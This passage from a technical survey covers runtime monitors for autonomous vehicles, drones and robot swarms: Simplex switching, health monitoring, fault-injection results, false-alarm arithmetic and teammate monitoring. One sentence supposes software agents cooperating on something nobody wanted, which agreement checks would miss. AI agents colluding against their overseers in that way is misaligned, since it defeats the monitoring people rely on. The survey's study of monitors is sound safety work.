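Filters also intervene earlier than switches. In the example, the filter prevents the vehicle from accelerating at 20 metres, although the vehicle could still brake to a stop from 10. Doubling *k* would let the vehicle hold its speed until 15 metres but make the later braking more sudden. Hobbs and colleagues simulated two switching designs and two filters on a similar problem, and the filters were slightly more conservative.

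### Chattering

If a decision module returns control to the main controller as soon as it can, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which is called chattering. The backup controller brings the vehicle just inside the edge, and the main controller immediately drives it back to the edge. Chattering wears out motors and brakes, and Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable. Their monitor switches to the backup controller when the pendulum's number reaches 1, but switches back only when it falls below 0.1. Other designs keep the backup controller in charge for a fixed time, or until a person hands control back.

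Researchers disagree about whether filters prevent chattering. Hobbs and colleagues write that filters do, because a filter's output changes smoothly as the state changes. Jäger and colleagues list chattering among the drawbacks of filters, because small fluctuations near the edge can turn the safety condition on and off repeatedly. Both claims may be right, since the smoothness follows from equations in which the state is known exactly, whereas a real vehicle's position and speed readings fluctuate.

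Blending mixes the two controllers' commands instead of choosing between them, with more weight on the backup controller near the edge of the safe region. The mixture is hard to verify, and Jäger and colleagues point out that conflicting commands can cancel each other. If the main controller steers left around a tree and the backup controller steers right, the average may steer the vehicle straight into it.

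### When the model is wrong

The 12-metre stopping distance assumes that the vehicle can brake at 5 m/s². If a wet road halves this to 2.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 2 + 20 = 22 metres to stop, but a monitor set to 12 metres will not intervene until only 12 remain. After the delay, 10 metres are left for braking, and the vehicle reaches the obstacle at √(10² − 2 × 2.5 × 10) m/s, or about 7 m/s. The proof contains no mistake, but its assumption about braking is no longer true, and a monitor that measures only speed and distance cannot detect this in advance.

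One remedy is to prove safety for a range of conditions. Hobbs and colleagues describe models with an unknown disturbance that stays within fixed limits, and the backup controller must keep the system safe under every such disturbance. For the vehicle, the designers could assume the wet road and set the monitor to intervene 22 metres from an obstacle. On a dry road it would then intervene 10 metres earlier than necessary. If the vehicle could detect obstacles only up to 12 metres ahead, it would have to drive at about 7.3 m/s instead of 10 m/s. A compromise of 15 metres would cover braking as weak as about 3.85 m/s², but not the wet road.

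Another remedy is to use a different recoverable set for each situation. Jäger and colleagues compute sets in advance for many combinations of conditions, and their monitor puts together the set that fits the current ones. The braking vehicle, for example, would need one distance for dry roads, another for wet roads, and a reliable way to tell which road it is on. To compute the sets, Jäger and colleagues start with a core of states from which the backup controller is certain to stabilise the robot, then add states from which the robot is certain to reach the core. The monitor can also choose among several backup controllers, for instance to recover faster.

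Jäger and colleagues tested the design in simulations and on a physical path-following robot, with a neural network as the main controller. They report that the robot stayed safe when they injected faults. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands. This suggests that a less conservative monitor can still be fast if most of the calculation happens beforehand.

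Engineers can also set the distances by experiment. Nesti and colleagues did so for a small rover because its wheels slid on the floor of their corridor. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the monitor limits its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stops it. They checked the distances by driving the rover towards a wall or obstacle at its top speed of about 3 m/s. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

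They used shorter distances at the sides because longer ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor only two metres wide. They considered these sufficient partly because the neural network never commands more than 1 m/s. But this makes the rover's safety depend on its main controller, a dependence Simplex is supposed to avoid. They also simulated an attack that doubled the speeds the network could command. The monitor slowed the rover several times and the rover reached the end of the corridor, but this is much weaker evidence than a proof.

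### When the monitor depends on perception

A monitor can only calculate a stopping distance for obstacles it has detected, so it needs a way to detect them that does not rely on the main controller's neural network. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design called Perception Simplex, in which the monitor has its own obstacle detector. This detector uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, and a conventional algorithm whose behaviour engineers can analyse. At a distance *x*, it is guaranteed to find any obstacle at least *kx* + *b* high, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. It can therefore find tall obstacles from further away than low ones. The maximum safe speed depends on the distance within which the detector is guaranteed to find the lowest obstacle that matters. If that distance is 12 metres, the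 vehicle in the braking example must not exceed 10 m/s.

Perception Simplex is very conservative, because its monitor has no lane information and may brake for an obstacle in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues let the monitor use the lane boundaries that the main controller's neural network detects. The monitor still brakes for obstacles in the vehicle's own lane, but it only releases the throttle for those in an adjacent lane and ignores those further to the side.

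Designers normally keep unverified information out of a safety monitor. Bansal and colleagues prove that the monitor may use it if it comes from a function independent of the obstacle detection being monitored, meaning that neither function feeds into the other. For example, the monitor may use lane boundaries, because they are still correct if only the network's obstacle detection fails, so the guarantee holds. They forbid the monitor from using any function that feeds into the obstacle detection, because a single fault there could cause errors in both the network and the monitor.

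The guarantee does not cover a simultaneous failure of lane detection and obstacle detection, and in that case the new design is riskier than the old one. If a fault has an even chance of passing along each link between components, the formulas in *Synergistic Simplex* give a probability of 0.5 that it affects the vehicle's driving decisions with the old design, 0.625 with the new one, and 0.75 without a monitor. *Synergistic Simplex* argues that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. But the two functions use the same sensor data, so glare could make both fail at once. The paper's definition of independence rules out faults that pass from one function to the other, but not common-cause failures like this one.

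Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a driving simulator. They recorded the main controller's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, as if the network had missed it. They ran each design ten times in each scenario. With an obstacle in the vehicle's lane, the main controller alone crashed every time, and both monitored designs always stopped. With an obstacle in the next lane, no design crashed, but Perception Simplex completed the route once, while the new design completed it seven times.

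The new design can also report the obstacle to the main controller and request another plan before braking. The driving software in the main tests could not accept such requests, so the researchers tested this feature separately, and the vehicle completed 29 of 39 runs. The tests show that the new design reduces unnecessary braking, but they assumed working sensors, stationary obstacles and correct lane detection, so they do not show how it behaves when those assumptions fail.

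### When no safe action is available

The invariance argument assumes that the system starts in a recoverable state, but outside events can put the system in an unrecoverable one. If a pedestrian steps out 6 metres in front of a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s, no braking command will stop the vehicle in time. Designers can reduce this risk beforehand, for example by lowering the speed limit near parked cars. In an unrecoverable state, the monitor can only limit the damage, and Hobbs and colleagues cite a method that chooses the least harmful response to an unavoidable collision.

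If a gust pushes an aircraft slightly outside the computed set, the aircraft may still be able to recover, because the computed set usually leaves out some recoverable states. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a buffer inside the set's edge and choosing a backup controller that steers the system back into the set. For filters, they recommend having a backup controller for when the optimisation problem has no solution.

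Two safety rules can also conflict, even when the system could obey either one alone. For example, an aircraft may be able to avoid the ground or a no-fly zone, but not both. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design with a separate monitor for each rule. This design deals with the most critical danger first, so the aircraft may enter the no-fly zone while avoiding the ground. A single monitor for both rules can look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. To guarantee that such a manoeuvre exists, engineers have to compute the recoverable set for both rules together.

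### Safe driving that fails the mission

A safety proof covers only the rules that define the safe set. A vehicle can avoid every collision and still skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or run out of fuel. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) put faults of this kind into the high-level commands of a simulated vehicle and ran 108 missions with each of six methods. Without a monitor, about 44% of the missions succeeded. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety did not change the success rate and detected none of the mission faults.

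The monitor that Tsai and Hariri propose also tracks checkpoints, restricted areas and remaining fuel. Before each command takes effect, it predicts several steps ahead and rejects the command if the vehicle would crash or could no longer complete its mission. With this monitor, about 73% of missions succeeded, and the rate of restricted-area violations fell from 31% to 15%. They also tested a monitor that checked the mission rules only in the current state. Its detection rate was 41%, but mission success stayed at 44% because it often intervened when the mission was already in serious trouble. A vehicle with too little fuel to reach its goal, like the braking vehicle at 11 metres, has not yet broken a rule but can no longer avoid failing.

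The invariance argument does not cover these missions. The monitor predicts only a fixed number of steps. Its fallback, slowing down and staying in lane, may not bring the vehicle back to a missed checkpoint. About 27% of the missions still failed.

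## Health monitoring tested with injected faults and benchmarks

Runtime assurance proofs assume that the machine's sensors, motors and brakes work as the model describes. The backup controller also depends on this assumption, since it cannot stop a car whose brakes have failed. Health monitoring checks the assumption while the machine runs. Real faults are rare, so researchers mostly test health monitors by fault injection, in which they deliberately damage or disturb a part and count how often the monitor detects the fault.

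### Limit checks and built-in tests

The simplest health monitor compares each reading with a fixed range. If a motor should stay below 90 °C, a reading of 140 °C raises an alarm. A built-in test gives a component a task with a known result. For example, an aircraft's computer can write a pattern to a memory chip and read it back, or move the rudder a few degrees before take-off and measure the movement.

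The right limits often depend on what the machine is doing. Tan, Minn and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones*, divided drone missions into five phases and searched flight logs for relations that almost always hold within a phase. For example, a drone's throttle should be zero while it is initialising. They added rules from industry experts, such as a maximum delay of two seconds between a command and the drone's response.

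A limit check cannot detect a wrong value that stays within its range. If the patrol aircraft's satellite receiver drifts by half a metre per second, every position it reports is still plausible.

### Comparing measurements with a prediction

To detect the drift, the monitor can subtract the inertial unit's predicted position from the receiver's reading to get a difference called the residual. Noise keeps the residual from being zero even in a healthy aircraft, so the monitor raises an alarm only when the residual exceeds a threshold.

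Suppose the monitor checks once a second and the threshold is 40 metres. Ignoring noise, the drift takes 80 seconds to reach it. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is faster for small, persistent faults. Each second, the monitor subtracts a noise allowance of, say, 5 metres from the residual and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. If the alarm is set at a total of 100, the monitor detects the same drift after 30 seconds.

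The monitor must then isolate the faulty part. With three sources of position, the pattern of disagreements identifies a single fault:

| Faulty source | Receiver against inertial unit | Receiver against camera | Inertial unit against camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | disagree | disagree | agree |
| Inertial unit | disagree | agree | disagree |
| Camera | agree | disagree | disagree |

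If two sources fail at once, all three comparisons may disagree, and the pattern no longer identifies the fault.

When engineers cannot write down an accurate model, a neural network can learn one from fault-free data. *Unsupervised Maneuver-Aware Acoustic Fault Detection for Autonomous Drones* (2026) describes a network that learned to reproduce the normal sound of a drone during each manoeuvre. A sound that it reproduces badly suggests a fault. The network detected cut propellers and deformed motor caps on three kinds of drone without any faulty examples in training. However, it can also reproduce a harmless sound badly if that sound was missing from the training data, which could cause a false alarm.

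### Diagnosis from a model of the parts

Consistency-based diagnosis uses a model of how each component behaves and how the components connect. The program first derives what the sensors should show if every component works. If the observations contradict this prediction, at least one component must be faulty, and the program searches for the most probable set of faults that would explain the observations.

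For example, a spacecraft's computer orders a thruster valve to open, but the accelerometer registers no push. The thruster's valve may be stuck, the fuel valve it shares with other thrusters may be shut, or the accelerometer may have failed. The computer then fires another thruster on the same fuel line. If the accelerometer registers that push, the fuel valve and the accelerometer both work, so the first thruster's valve is most likely stuck.

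*A Model-Based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* reports that NASA's Livingstone program used one model and one reasoning engine for tasks that included recovering from faults and avoiding them. Together with planning and execution software, Livingstone guided a simulated spacecraft into orbit around Saturn despite at least half a dozen failures, some of which were unplanned bugs in the simulator.

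In May 1999 Livingstone flew on the Deep Space 1 probe as the diagnostic part of Remote Agent, an experiment in letting software command a spacecraft. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) describes the experiment's purpose as testing the limits of spacecraft autonomy. Engineers simulated several failures. In the last, according to SpaceDaily, Remote Agent detected a thruster stuck in the "off" position and switched to a different set of thrusters. The experiment demonstrated diagnosis and recovery on a real spacecraft, but it included too few simulated failures to estimate a detection rate.

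The first version of Livingstone gave operators only one explanation for a failure. Its successor, which flew on the Earth-observing satellite EO-1, kept several and revised them as new data arrived. This helps when the most probable explanation turns out to be wrong. Neither version could reason about a connection missing from its model, such as a hot pipe that warms a nearby sensor.

### Predicting remaining life

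Prognostics means predicting when a component will stop being usable. The monitor estimates the component's present condition, simulates its wear under the expected load, and finds when the component will cross a limit. If the patrol aircraft's battery holds 200 watt-hours above its reserve and the motors draw 800 watts, the aircraft has 15 minutes left, enough for a 12-minute flight home. A headwind that raises the draw to 1,200 watts cuts the time to 10 minutes, so the aircraft would need its reserve to get home.

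The prediction therefore depends on the future load as well as the battery. Engineers can run the simulation many times with different winds and report the probability that the battery reaches its reserve too early. If this happens in 50 of 1,000 runs, the estimated risk is 5%, provided the simulated winds resemble the real ones.

### Temporal logic combined with probability

Rozier and Schumann describe R2U2, which combines several of these methods in layers. Filters clean the sensor signals, and simple tests turn them into statements such as "the aircraft is climbing". Temporal-logic observers check requirements such as "the aircraft climbs within five seconds of a climb command". A Bayesian network, which links causes to evidence with probabilities, then uses the results to estimate which component has failed.

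Suppose that satellite receivers fail five times as often as inertial units. If the two disagree, the odds are 5 to 1 that the receiver is at fault. The position calculated from camera images then agrees with the receiver's, which engineers estimate is 50 times more likely if the inertial unit is the faulty one. The odds become 50 to 5, or 10 to 1, that the inertial unit is at fault. But if that agreement is really only 3 times more likely, the receiver is still more likely to be at fault, so a bad estimate can lead the monitor to identify the wrong part as faulty.

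*Towards Real-time, On-board, Hardware-supported Sensor and Software Health Management* describes a version of R2U2 that runs on a separate chip and only reads signals, so engineers can add it without costly recertification of the flight software. The paper demonstrates the design on flight data from NASA's Swift aircraft. A later extension adds prognostics, so R2U2 can immediately estimate whether a rule such as "the battery will still be good in ten minutes" will hold.

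### When a learned component is wrong but nothing is broken

A neural network can mistake a fishing boat for a patrol boat even when the camera, the computer and the network's stored weights are all intact, so hardware checks will not detect the error. One alternative is to estimate how uncertain the network is. Most classifiers output a confidence score, but Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that neural networks are often too confident when they are wrong. Disagreement within an ensemble of separately trained networks also indicates uncertainty, but the networks may agree on the same mistake if they all learned from the same unrepresentative images.

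Conformal prediction uses a network's past errors to set a margin for its new predictions. Suppose a network draws a box around the runway in a landing image. Engineers take 1,000 images that they did not use for training and measure how much they must enlarge each box to contain the whole runway. They then enlarge every new box by an amount that was enough for slightly more than 95% of those images. On average, the new boxes will contain the whole runway at least 95% of the time. This guarantee holds only if the new images come from the same conditions as the 1,000 images, so a margin calibrated on clear days has no such guarantee in fog.

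Other monitors try to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes covariate shift, in which familiar things look different, as when fog covers a runway, from semantic shift, in which the content is new, such as a kind of boat absent from the training images. Neither kind of shift necessarily causes an error, and a network that copes well with fog may still fail on an ordinary image.

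*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a common score for these monitors, the "false positive rate at 95% true positives". This score is easy to misread because the "positives" are familiar images. A false positive is therefore an unfamiliar image that the monitor accepts, which this report calls a missed detection. The score fixes the false-alarm rate at 5% of familiar images, or 30 false alarms a minute for a camera that takes ten images a second.

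A monitor can also compare the network's output with another sensor, if a suitable one exists, or with the network's own earlier output. For example, the aircraft's position from satellite navigation predicts roughly where the runway should appear in the image, and the runway cannot jump sideways between two frames. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a component report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, so that later software does not treat an unreliable output as correct.

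Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a runway detector, using 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways absent from its training data. The first monitor checked whether the aircraft was within the permitted range of approach positions and angles. The second checked four properties of the image, including brightness and the number of edges. The third compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections in training. The detector made an error on about 20% of the images.

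| Monitor | Share of all images rejected | Share of detector errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 21% | 23% |
| Unfamiliar input | 19% | 20% |
| Model error | 11% | 20% |
| All three together | 41% | 48% |

A monitor that rejected 41% of the images at random would catch about 41% of the errors, so catching 48% is a small improvement. Only the model-error monitor did much better than chance. The comparison is a little unfair to the operating-domain monitor, which is meant to reject images from outside the permitted range even when the detector is right. But the three monitors together rejected 39% of the images that the detector handled correctly. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

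They also added fog, blur, noise and changes in brightness. With medium defocus blur, the unfamiliar-input monitor rejected every image, including the 58% that the detector got right. With medium frosted-glass blur, the monitor caught only about 16% of the errors. Its success depended on whether a disturbance changed the four properties it measured.

### Results from drones with injected faults

Researchers often inject faults into drones by damaging propellers, because they can cut a blade by a known amount and the drone can still fly. Sarker, Dabaghian and colleagues (2026), in *A Machine Learning Framework for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Severity Prediction*, removed 5% to 20% of the blade length from one rotor at a time on a six-rotor drone. A neural network estimated the damage to each rotor from ten-second windows of flight data. Khushivant (2026), in *HEP Statistical Inference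 for UAV Fault Detection*, applied methods from particle physics to 18 recorded flights of another six-rotor drone, six healthy and twelve with chipped blades. The program compares each 1.3-second window of vibration data with statistical models of healthy flight and of damage to each rotor. Tan and colleagues simulated strong wind, a weakened actuator, two false sensor readings and an engine failure.

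| Study | Correct detection | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarker and colleagues | over 99% accuracy for each rotor | not reported | not reported |
| Khushivant | 80% of faulty windows | 20.4% of healthy windows | not measured from fault onset |
| Khushivant | 95% of faulty windows | 69.4% of healthy windows | not measured from fault onset |
| Tan and colleagues | 93.84% on average | 2.33% of data points | about 1.3 seconds of computing per data point |

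Much of the gap between the two propeller studies probably comes from how they divided their data. Sarker and colleagues assigned windows at random to training and testing, so windows from the same flight could appear in both, and the network could do well by recognising the flight. Khushivant tested each flight with models trained only on the other 17, which is closer to real use. Sarker and colleagues cite an earlier detector that scored over 99% in simulation and 76.3% on real indoor flights.

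Khushivant also claims to detect 93% of the larger cuts and 81% of the smaller ones with 5% false alarms. These figures cannot come from the same held-out test, where 80% detection came with 20.4% false alarms. A threshold can look better than it is when researchers evaluate it on the same data they used to set it. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of failure warnings for a robot-control network, treats such a result as a calibration check, not as an estimate of false alarms on new data.

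Khushivant got better results by declaring a fault only if most windows in a flight looked faulty. The program then detected all twelve faulty flights and wrongly flagged one of the six healthy ones. With only six healthy flights, this result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from under 1% to over 60%. The vote also requires data from the whole flight, so it comes too late to save that flight. A CUSUM detector raised an alarm after about 21 seconds on average, but it also eventually raised one on every healthy flight.

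Tan and colleagues tested for false alarms on simulated missions with random routes, after training on a fixed route. An older neural-network detector raised false alarms on 13% to 38% of the data points, depending on its threshold. Their own method combined rules with a vote among five statistical models. The rules caught a barometer status stuck at zero every time, while the models caught it in under 3% of cases because a constant value did not look unusual. For an actuator reduced to 70% of its capacity, the rules detected 28% of the data points and the models 64%. Together they detected only 68%, far below the method's 93.84% average.

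None of these experiments measured the time from the start of a fault to a reliable alarm. *Diffuse to Detect* (2025) uses flights in which faults begin in mid-air. Its 23 test flights with a total loss of engine power contain 362 seconds of post-failure data in total, an average of about 16 seconds per flight. A detector that needs 21 seconds may therefore be useless for this kind of fault, even if it is accurate.

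### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor performs far better than these. It detects 99% of faults and raises one false alarm per 100 flying hours, and the aircraft has one fault per 1,000 hours. In 1,000 hours we should expect 0.99 real alarms and 10 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

0.99 / (0.99 + 10) ≈ 9%

Perfect detection would barely change the share of alarms that are real, because 1 / 11 is also about 9%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. At one false alarm per 1,000 hours, half the alarms would be real. For 90% to be real, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in about 9,000 hours. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, engineers would need roughly 27,000 hours of healthy operation without a false alarm, but Khushivant's healthy recordings last about ten minutes in total.

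An automatic shutdown can still be worthwhile when 91% of alarms are false. If every undetected fault destroys the aircraft and an alarm only sends it home, the monitor saves about one aircraft for every ten patrols it interrupts needlessly. But if an alarm triggers an emergency landing with a 1% chance of a crash, and only one fault in 20 would have caused a crash, the monitor prevents about 0.05 crashes in 1,000 hours and causes about 0.11. The aircraft would then be safer without it. Designers can reduce the harm by having the monitor start with a mild response, such as a second test, and trigger a landing only if that test also finds a fault.

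False alarms also affect the operator's trust. If each alarm has a 9% chance of being real, there is a 39% chance that the first ten are all false. An operator who starts to ignore alarms after that may also ignore a real one. Giving the reason for an alarm may help operators judge it. When Tan and colleagues showed 20 students simulated anomalies, 18 identified the problem from the broken rules and only 3 from the raw data. However, the students knew something was wrong, so the experiment does not show whether explanations keep people attentive through months of false alarms.

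### Faults that nobody injected

A detection rate from injected faults applies to the types and severity of fault that the researchers chose. Tan and colleagues represented a broken roll sensor by fixing its reading at the maximum, which is much easier to detect than a slow drift. Sarker and colleagues balanced their cut propellers to remove extra vibration, whereas a blade that hits a branch breaks unevenly. They acknowledge that their network still needs testing on unseen faults, including greater damage and combinations of faults.

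Researchers can broaden the range of faults they inject by using accident records, random disturbances and faults chosen by an independent team. But they cannot calculate what share of all possible faults they have covered, because nobody has a complete list.

A system can also be healthy but pursue the wrong goal. Suppose the operator enters the wrong identification number, and the patrol aircraft follows a ferry instead of a smuggler's boat. Its position is accurate, its motors work, and its classifier correctly labels the ferry, so every residual stays close to zero. To detect the mistake, a monitor would have to compare the aircraft's behaviour with the purpose of the mission. A teammate with access to the plan may be able to do this.

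## Robots that monitor other robots

A robot can miss its own fault when it depends on the faulty part to check itself. If a ground robot's wheels spin in loose sand, its wheel sensors report normal progress, but a robot parked nearby can see that it isn't moving. A robot also can't tell that its own locating beacon has become too weak, because it still receives the other robots' signals. In *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, O'Keeffe (2024) solves this by having neighbours report whether they can sense each other. If a robot can sense a neighbour that can't sense it, the first robot's beacon is probably weak.

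A robot that monitors a teammate needs a model of what the teammate should be doing, observations of what it is doing, and a rule for deciding when a difference counts as a fault. For example, a patrol aircraft might follow a ferry because the operator entered the wrong identification number. A wingman with the correct number could detect the mistake by watching which boat the aircraft follows. If the operator sent both aircraft the wrong number, the wingman's model would contain the same error, and it would miss the mistake.

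### Inferring a teammate's plan

Kaminka and Tambe (2000), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, studied simulated helicopter pilots in ModSAF, a virtual battlefield. On one mission, a scout and two attack helicopters had to fly to a waypoint, where the attackers would land while the scout flew on to find the enemy. One attacker flew on with the scout because its sensor missed the waypoint. On another mission, an attacker missed the radio message to join the scout and stayed behind indefinitely. Kaminka and Tambe collected dozens of such failures from ModSAF and from simulated robot football. The programs detected none of them. People watching the screen usually noticed them quickly, because one helicopter was doing something different from the others.

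Constant radio reports were not a practical solution, since the helicopters operated among enemies and in some cases the radio itself had failed. The monitor therefore infers each teammate's plan from its movements:

1. It stores a library of team plans, with the behaviour each role should show in each plan.
2. For each teammate, it lists every plan that fits the observed movements. An attacker that has landed may be waiting at the waypoint, or headquarters may have ordered it to halt.
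3. It chooses one plan per teammate and compares them. All members should be following the same team plan, so any difference is a failure.
4. It looks for the cause in the conditions that start and end each plan. The attacker that is still flying can infer that its landed teammate has detected the waypoint, and can then land too.

Kaminka and Tambe call this socially attentive monitoring, because it checks the relations between team members and not their progress towards a goal.

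### One monitor or several

Step 3 is difficult because movements are ambiguous. The scout flies forward both before and after the waypoint, so an attacker can't tell which plan the scout is following. The monitor can assume either the most or the least agreement that the observations allow. Kaminka and Tambe tried both rules on all eight combinations of helicopters missing the waypoint. The team disagreed about the plan in six of them.

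| Monitor | Rule | Disagreements detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker | assume most agreement | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| One attacker | assume least agreement | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |
| Scout | assume most agreement | 6 of 6 | 0 of 2 |

They prove that the pattern in the first two rows holds generally. If the team agrees, full agreement is one of the possible interpretations, so a monitor that assumes the most agreement never raises a false alarm, which they call sound detection. A monitor that assumes the least agreement never misses a disagreement, which they call complete detection. No fixed rule based only on the amount of agreement can be both sound and complete, because a team that agrees and a team that disagrees can produce identical observations. One attacker can apply both rules and use the radio only when the rules give different answers, which happened in four of the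 eight cases.

The scout did better because the attackers behave less ambiguously, flying before the waypoint and landing after it. But the scout would miss other disagreements, as the team's four plans show.

| Team plan | Attackers | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Fly to the waypoint | fly | fly |
| Wait at the waypoint | land | fly |
| Halt on orders | land | land |
| Join the scout | fly | land |

Suppose the scout is still flying to the waypoint while the attackers have switched to joining it. The scout detects nothing, because the attackers fly in both plans. The attackers detect the disagreement, because they expect the scout to be on the ground. For any two plans in the table, at least one role looks different. Kaminka and Tambe prove that if every member of such a team runs a simple monitor that watches the roles that differ and assumes the most agreement, every disagreement will be detected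 by at least one member and no alarm will be false, which one monitor can't guarantee alone.

The proof assumes that the library always includes the plan a teammate is following, and that the team doesn't split into groups with different plans. Detecting a failure is also easier than diagnosing its cause. In one test, the scout's monitor correctly detected that two attackers had not joined the scout, but wrongly inferred that headquarters had ordered them to halt.

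A team can also fail while its members agree with each other. If all three helicopters miss the waypoint, they fly on together and no monitor raises an alarm. A check for agreement would also miss software agents that cooperate on something nobody wanted.

In their football tests, Kaminka and Tambe used recorded games to measure how long players took to agree on a new team plan. The defenders of their 1997 team took 6.8 time steps on average with communication and 57.5 without it. The defenders of their 1998 team took 4.0 and 13.0. Losing communication significantly worsened the 1997 team's results but not the 1998 team's. Kaminka and Tambe attribute the difference to the 1998 players sensing the game around them better and so depending less on messages.

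### Heartbeats and outliers

Robot swarms are large groups in which each robot reacts mainly to its neighbours. The simplest way to monitor them is with heartbeats, short signals that each robot sends at regular intervals. If the signals stop, the neighbours treat the robot as failed. Suppose each robot sends one heartbeat a second, the radio loses 10% of them at random, and three losses in a row trigger an alarm. A healthy robot will then cause a false alarm about every 18 minutes. Requiring five losses in a row reduces this to about one every 31 hours and delays detection by only two seconds. These figures don't apply during jamming, which can block many heartbeats in a row.

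A robot with a working radio and broken wheels will keep sending heartbeats. In *Bugs with Features*, Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025) show that such a robot can badly disrupt a swarm whose members try to keep a set distance from their neighbours, because the healthy robots cluster around it as if it were an anchor.

Behavioural outlier detection can catch a faulty robot by comparing its movements with those of the others. It needs no detailed model of the task, because it uses the group's behaviour as the standard for what is normal. Suppose five robots should move at 10 cm/s, and the monitor flags any robot whose speed differs from the median by more than 3 cm/s. If one robot slows to 4 cm/s, the median is still 10 cm/s, and the monitor flags that robot.

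Now suppose that sand slows three of the robots to 4 cm/s. The speeds are 4, 4, 4, 10 and 10, so the median is 4. The monitor flags the two healthy robots and accepts the three slow ones. Using the mean, 6.4 cm/s, gives the same result. Comparing each speed with the specified 10 cm/s would correctly flag the three slow robots, but would also flag every robot whenever the task requires them to slow down. A monitor could make both comparisons and report a possible common cause when the median itself is far from the specification.

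### A monitor modelled on the immune system

O'Keeffe tested a more elaborate outlier detector in simulation, on swarms of up to 20 wheeled robots that collected items and carried them to a base. Each robot stores five-second recordings of its own speed, turning rate and power use, which act as antibodies. A recording's score rises if it matches the robot's recent behaviour and falls if it matches the behaviour of other robots. A high score means the robot keeps doing something the others don't, so the monitor flags it as faulty. The monitor can also store recordings from earlier faults, and matching one of these raises the score further.

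Most earlier swarm studies disabled a few robots suddenly, but O'Keeffe simulated gradual wear. Each motor's condition started near 1 and fell towards 0, and O'Keeffe wanted the monitor to flag a robot once its motors fell below 0.75. With one robot in ten wearing out, the monitor without a memory flagged it for 64% to 78% of the time its motors were below that level. Adding a memory raised this to between 79% and 86%. The typical healthy robot caused no false alarms. But even with a memory, the first alarm came late, typically after the motors had worn to between 0.54 and 0.60. The robots could still reach the base for repair then, since they got stuck only at about 0.3.

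The monitor also reported which motors had worn out. It was right in 87% of the cases where a fault was real and it had a matching recording. However, both motors had worn out in 75% of all detections, so a monitor that always reported "both" would also often be right.

The results also support the five-robot example. False alarms were rare when five or fewer of the ten robots were wearing out but increased when six or more were, especially in monitors with a memory. O'Keeffe explains that when most robots are worn, they make each other's behaviour look normal, and a healthy robot can become the outlier. In another test, most of the robots suddenly lost a third of their motor condition, and most of those affected went undetected, even by monitors with a memory.

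In the final tests, swarms with the monitor collected 70% to 97% as many items as swarms in which the simulator provided each robot's exact condition. Those runs lasted only 15 minutes. When the robots had to stay within range of one another to navigate, many ended with badly worn motors that the monitor hadn't flagged, partly because it can detect little about a robot's motors while the robot is waiting.

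### Watching from a moving robot

O'Keeffe's robots send each other their measurements, whereas Shefi and colleagues wanted robots to detect stuck neighbours by camera alone. This is difficult when the observer is moving, because a healthy neighbour driving alongside appears to stand still and a stuck one appears to move away. The observer could subtract its own motion, but wheel slip or a collision can make its estimate of that motion wrong.

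One method for detecting faulty robots in a swarm is based on locusts, which alternate between walking and pausing. Each robot stops from time to time and marks as a suspect any neighbour that doesn't move during the pause. Two healthy robots that pause together will therefore mark each other. When robots avoided every suspect, the swarm broke into groups heading in different directions. The method worked better when robots treated each suspect as faulty only half the time, at random, and as a normal neighbour otherwise.

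In simulated swarms of 25, 40 and 60 robots, with up to 20% of them stuck, this method kept the healthy robots better aligned than the same controller without pauses. The pauses slowed swarms without faults, because some robots were stopped at any given time. The simulation assumed that a robot can recognise a neighbour even when another robot partly hides it, and it left out errors caused by limited image resolution.

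### Faults that come and go

A robot may also pass on wrong information only occasionally, for instance when buildings block its satellite signal. Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive—reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*, studied swarms that hold a formation behind a leader. Each follower gets position data from one or two robots ahead of it. Before any fault occurs, the robots set up backup routes to the leader. Each follower then checks whether its usual data differ from the backup data by more than noise would explain. If at least half of its backup routes indicate a fault, it switches to one of them until the fault passes.

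In simulations of 20 robots, detection was poor when faults were rare. With one faulty source and a 2% communication error rate, accuracy was about 22% when faults had a 1% chance of occurring and about 90% when they had a 50% chance. False alarms were also most common when faults were rare. At the lowest fault and noise levels, the false-alarm rate was 33%, which would make most alarms false.

Oğuz and colleagues also simulated 200 robots with a fault probability of 10%. Without the method, almost every robot had lost the formation within 25 seconds. With it, nearly all of them held the formation until a 20-second burst in which the fault probability rose to 35%, and about half were lost by the end. They attribute these losses to the number of undetected faults. But in their own example, the undetected fault rate is 4% before such a burst and 3.5% during it, which doesn't explain why errors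 grew faster. The method also assumes that the leader and at least one route to it are free of faults.

### Teammates that send false reports

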